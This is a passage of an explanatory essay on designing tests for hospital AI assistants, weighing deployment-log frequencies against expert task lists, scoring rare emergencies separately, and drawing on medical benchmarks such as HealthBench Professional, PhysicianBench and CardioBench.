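Early logs can also be unrepresentative because people are still exploring the tool. In the Brussels pilot, 28 senior doctors used the assistant for differential diagnosis (working out which conditions could explain a patient's symptoms) in 25.1% of conversations. After the whole hospital gained access, the broader category of decision support accounted for only 11.0%, though some of the fall may be because nurses and students had joined. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* (Souaid, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift at the Mayo Clinic. Within two months,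 reported use there moved from clinical reasoning and administration towards documentation, summaries and research, but the two surveys had only 20 and 17 respondents. Still, evaluators who want stable weights should wait until people are used to the tool.

### Four explanations for a mismatch

If a task is common in a deployment log but missing from an expert list, the experts may have forgotten it. If a listed task is rare in the log, something may be preventing users from using the system for it, the system may do it badly, or the task may seldom arise but have serious consequences. Evaluators need different evidence to check each explanation, and each affects the test differently.

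| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What to do in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Experts forgot the task | Experts who see examples from the log accept it as part of the field | Add it |
| Users face a barrier | Use rises when access improves and the model stays the same | Keep it, and give the system the information it would have without the barrier |
| The system does it badly | The system fails direct tests, or use rises when its output improves and access stays the same | Keep it, and don't lower its weight because of low use |
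| The task is rare but grave | Records of the work show few cases, and experts expect serious harm from a mistake | Test it separately, with enough cases to detect failures |

Evaluators can check for forgotten tasks by showing experts a sample of logged requests that match nothing on the list. The experts then have to decide which requests belong to the field, because logs contain irrelevant ones. Users at the children's hospital, for example, asked for a joke and a tagline for a baby-shower game. Experts may also have left a task out on purpose, so it helps to ask them why it is missing.

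Note-taking is a likely example of a barrier. It made up 1.3% of chats on Stanford's separate website but 20.7% of conversations in Brussels, where the assistant could read the record. Poor performance is a less convincing explanation for Stanford's low figure, since note-writing was among the tasks models did best in MedHELM. But the Brussels assistant used a newer model, so better access may not explain the whole difference.

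Qiu and colleagues suggest that the doctors in their study asked few clinical questions because they were cautious about sharing patient information, because typing in a full history takes effort, and because the models handled complex cases poorly. They cannot tell from their log which of these reasons applied. A hospital could find out by giving half its clinicians an assistant that reads the patient record and the other half the same model without access to the record. If the reason is that the model handles complex cases poorly, both groups should avoid the same tasks.

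A task may also be missing from a chat log because another AI product does it. Griot and colleagues describe "ambient scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the note. In a hospital that uses them, doctors may never ask a chat assistant for a note even though AI drafts most of their notes. Evaluators should find out what other tools people use before treating a task as unimportant.

Some evidence suggests that poor output reduces use even when access is easy. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports on 75 health professionals in New York whose software drafted replies to patients' messages. They didn't have to request a draft or paste anything in, yet overall use was only 19.4%. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the developers refined the instructions to the model. Growing familiarity may have contributed, but the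 increase suggests that the low use was partly due to the quality of the drafts.

Users' ratings of ChatEHR's five most common tasks ranged from 72.6% positive for summarising a patient's history to 95.6% for identifying barriers to discharge. Only about two-thirds of all ratings were positive, so the less common tasks must have been rated lower on average. This could mean that staff make fewer requests of the kinds ChatEHR handles badly, or that unusual requests are harder.

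User ratings are too sparse and uneven to show on their own which tasks an AI system does badly. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, found 1,196 ratings among 74,729 interactions with ChatEHR up to April 2026, or 1.6%. Registered nurses rated answers relatively often, while doctors in training used the system frequently but seldom rated it. The researchers could better predict which answers users would reject when they knew the user's role, the user's department and the model that answered, as well as the request. A user may also reject a correct answer because of its style. Evaluators can use negative ratings to choose tasks for closer testing, but they need experts to check the answers before concluding that the system does a task badly.

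Evaluators need records of the work itself, such as admissions or incident reports, to show that a task is rare in the job. A task's absence from an AI log is weak evidence of this, because most tasks are absent. Alain, Crick and colleagues, in *Evaluating User Interactions and Adoption Patterns of Generative AI in Health Care*, used Anthropic's published data on over 4 million conversations with Claude to see which O\*NET tasks appeared. An average of 21.13% of tasks appeared across all occupations. For medical records technicians, 13 of 20 tasks appeared, compared with 3 of 22 for respiratory therapists. The therapists' other 19 tasks aren't necessarily rare in the job, because many health care jobs involve physical work, which people have little reason to bring to a chat system.

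The same comparison is possible for any occupation in O\*NET, although O\*NET is a government database rather than an expert panel, and one can't tell from the Claude data whether users were professionals. An evaluator of accounting software could list the tasks that accountants rate as important but that rarely appear in the log, then look for evidence for each explanation.

More than one explanation can apply to the same task. Billing made up only 0.35% of chats on Stanford's separate website, perhaps because staff had to paste in records, because early models assigned billing codes badly, or because few of the users handled bills. An evaluator who doesn't know which of these apply has no good reason to drop billing from a test of hospital work.

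### How the choice of weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI systems. It tests both on four tasks and has two sets of weights for them, one from a panel of senior clinicians and one from the log of its current assistant. The figures are invented.

| Task | Experts' weight | Log's weight | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a patient's record | 20% | 50% | 95% | 80% |
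| Draft a letter or email | 10% | 30% | 90% | 85% |
| Check for drug interactions | 30% | 15% | 70% | 90% |
| Recognise that a patient is getting worse | 40% | 5% | 60% | 80% |
| **Overall score, experts' weights** | | | **73%** | **83.5%** |
| **Overall score, log's weights** | | | **88%** | **83%** |

System B wins by 10.5 points with the experts' weights but loses by 5 points with the log's. System A's score changes by 15 points because its performance is uneven across tasks, while System B's hardly changes.

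The hospital could average the two sets of weights, but the result would depend on how much each set counts. If the log's weights count for a fraction λ and the experts' weights for the rest, System A's lead is:

5λ − 10.5(1 − λ)

This is zero when λ is 10.5/15.5, or about 0.68, so System A leads only if the log gets more than 68% of the weight. An evaluator can publish this break-even point along with both scores, so that readers who would weight the log differently can see which system to prefer.

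A hospital can use the log's weights to estimate which system would complete more of the requests that staff make now, and the experts' weights to estimate which would do better on the work that clinicians consider most important. As in the accountants' case, the log may also understate demand for tasks that the current assistant does badly, so a hospital that chose System A could be disappointed when staff tried to use it for more demanding work.

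### Rare emergencies

Frequency is an especially poor guide to coverage when a single mistake can do permanent harm. Suppose a hospital's staff send an AI assistant 100,000 requests a year, and ten of them concern patients whose back pain comes from pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine. Without urgent surgery, these patients could lose control of their bladder or the use of their legs. A system that missed all ten cases would lose only 0.01 percentage points from a score weighted by frequency.

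A random sample of the log would probably not reveal the problem. The chance that 500 requests include at least one of these cases is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If a type of emergency appears in about one of every 10,000 requests, evaluators would need to sample about 30,000 requests to have a 95% chance of finding even one case. Having experts write or select cases of that emergency is much more efficient. They need a fair number of cases, because a system that handled all 30 cases in a test correctly could still have a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, at 95% confidence. With 300 correct cases, the limit would fall to about 1%.

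The test should also include patients with ordinary back pain, since a system that called every case an emergency would otherwise get a perfect score. In practice, such a system would send many people for unnecessary scans, and doctors might learn to ignore its warnings.

Giving the emergency more weight in the overall score only partly solves the problem. Even if it counted for 20%, a system that missed every case could still score 80% by doing everything else perfectly. Scoring the emergency separately, with a minimum standard, prevents success on common tasks from hiding the failure.

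Frequency is still useful for estimating how many people a failure would affect. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reported that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week. If only one in 100,000 of them had a particular emergency, that would be 2,300 people a week. A task can therefore be too rare to appear in a sample and still affect many people.

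### Tests that combine expert judgment and records

Several medical benchmarks already combine material from practice with expert judgment. For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI reduced 15,079 conversations between doctors and an AI system to 525 cases from 26 specialties, according to *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system tested on this benchmark. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that doctors then wrote marking criteria for each case. The conversations show how doctors phrase their requests, including follow-up questions in 22% of cases, and the criteria record what experts want in the answer.

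The final cases have a different mix from the original conversations. OpenAI kept only 3.5% of the conversations, chose cases it considered especially informative, and included some adversarial cases, which are designed to make a model fail. It used stratified sampling, which divides the conversations into groups and draws cases from each. This helps ensure that small groups have enough cases, but a plain average then gives those groups too much influence for estimating everyday performance.

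Evaluators can correct for a test that over-represents some groups of tasks if they know each group's original share. Suppose documentation makes up 10% of doctors' conversations but 40% of a test, and a system scores 90% on documentation and 60% on everything else. Its average on the test is 72%, but its score with the original weights is 63% (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 60%). Publishing the original shares would let readers calculate both scores.

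Records of ordinary work can supply tasks that doctors never bring to an AI system. *PhysicianBench* (2026) builds tasks for AI agents from real electronic consultations, in which a family doctor sends a question to a specialist, who reads the patient's record and writes back. Doctors reviewed each task over several rounds. The questions arose because a doctor needed a colleague's help, so a task cannot be missing from this source just because AI does it badly.

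Consultation records omit questions that family doctors could answer themselves, and probably most emergencies, which can't wait for a written reply. PhysicianBench has only 100 cases across 21 specialties, or about five each, which is too few to compare a system's performance between specialties. The researchers recast some consultations as tasks for other roles and settings. This broadens the test, but the mix of cases no longer matches the original consultations.

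*CardioBench* (2026), a test of heart medicine, deliberately covers emergencies. Its early-warning cases show the model a patient's condition as it develops, before anyone has named the emergency. In its rescue cases, the emergency is already clear and the model has to choose what to do first. Separating the two is useful because a model may choose the right treatment for a condition that it would have failed to recognise.

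To build a test for the hospital's assistant, an evaluator could start with every task that appears in the expert list, the log or the records of ordinary work. Experts would remove tasks outside the field and mark those where a mistake could do serious harm. With 600 test items, the evaluator might allocate 300 according to the log, 200 to important tasks missing from the log, and 100 to emergencies and the ordinary cases that resemble them. The evaluator would score each part separately.

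These numbers are only an example, and an evaluator would choose others for a hospital with few emergencies or an assistant designed for a narrow set of tasks. The evaluator should reclassify the log regularly and ask the experts to review new tasks.
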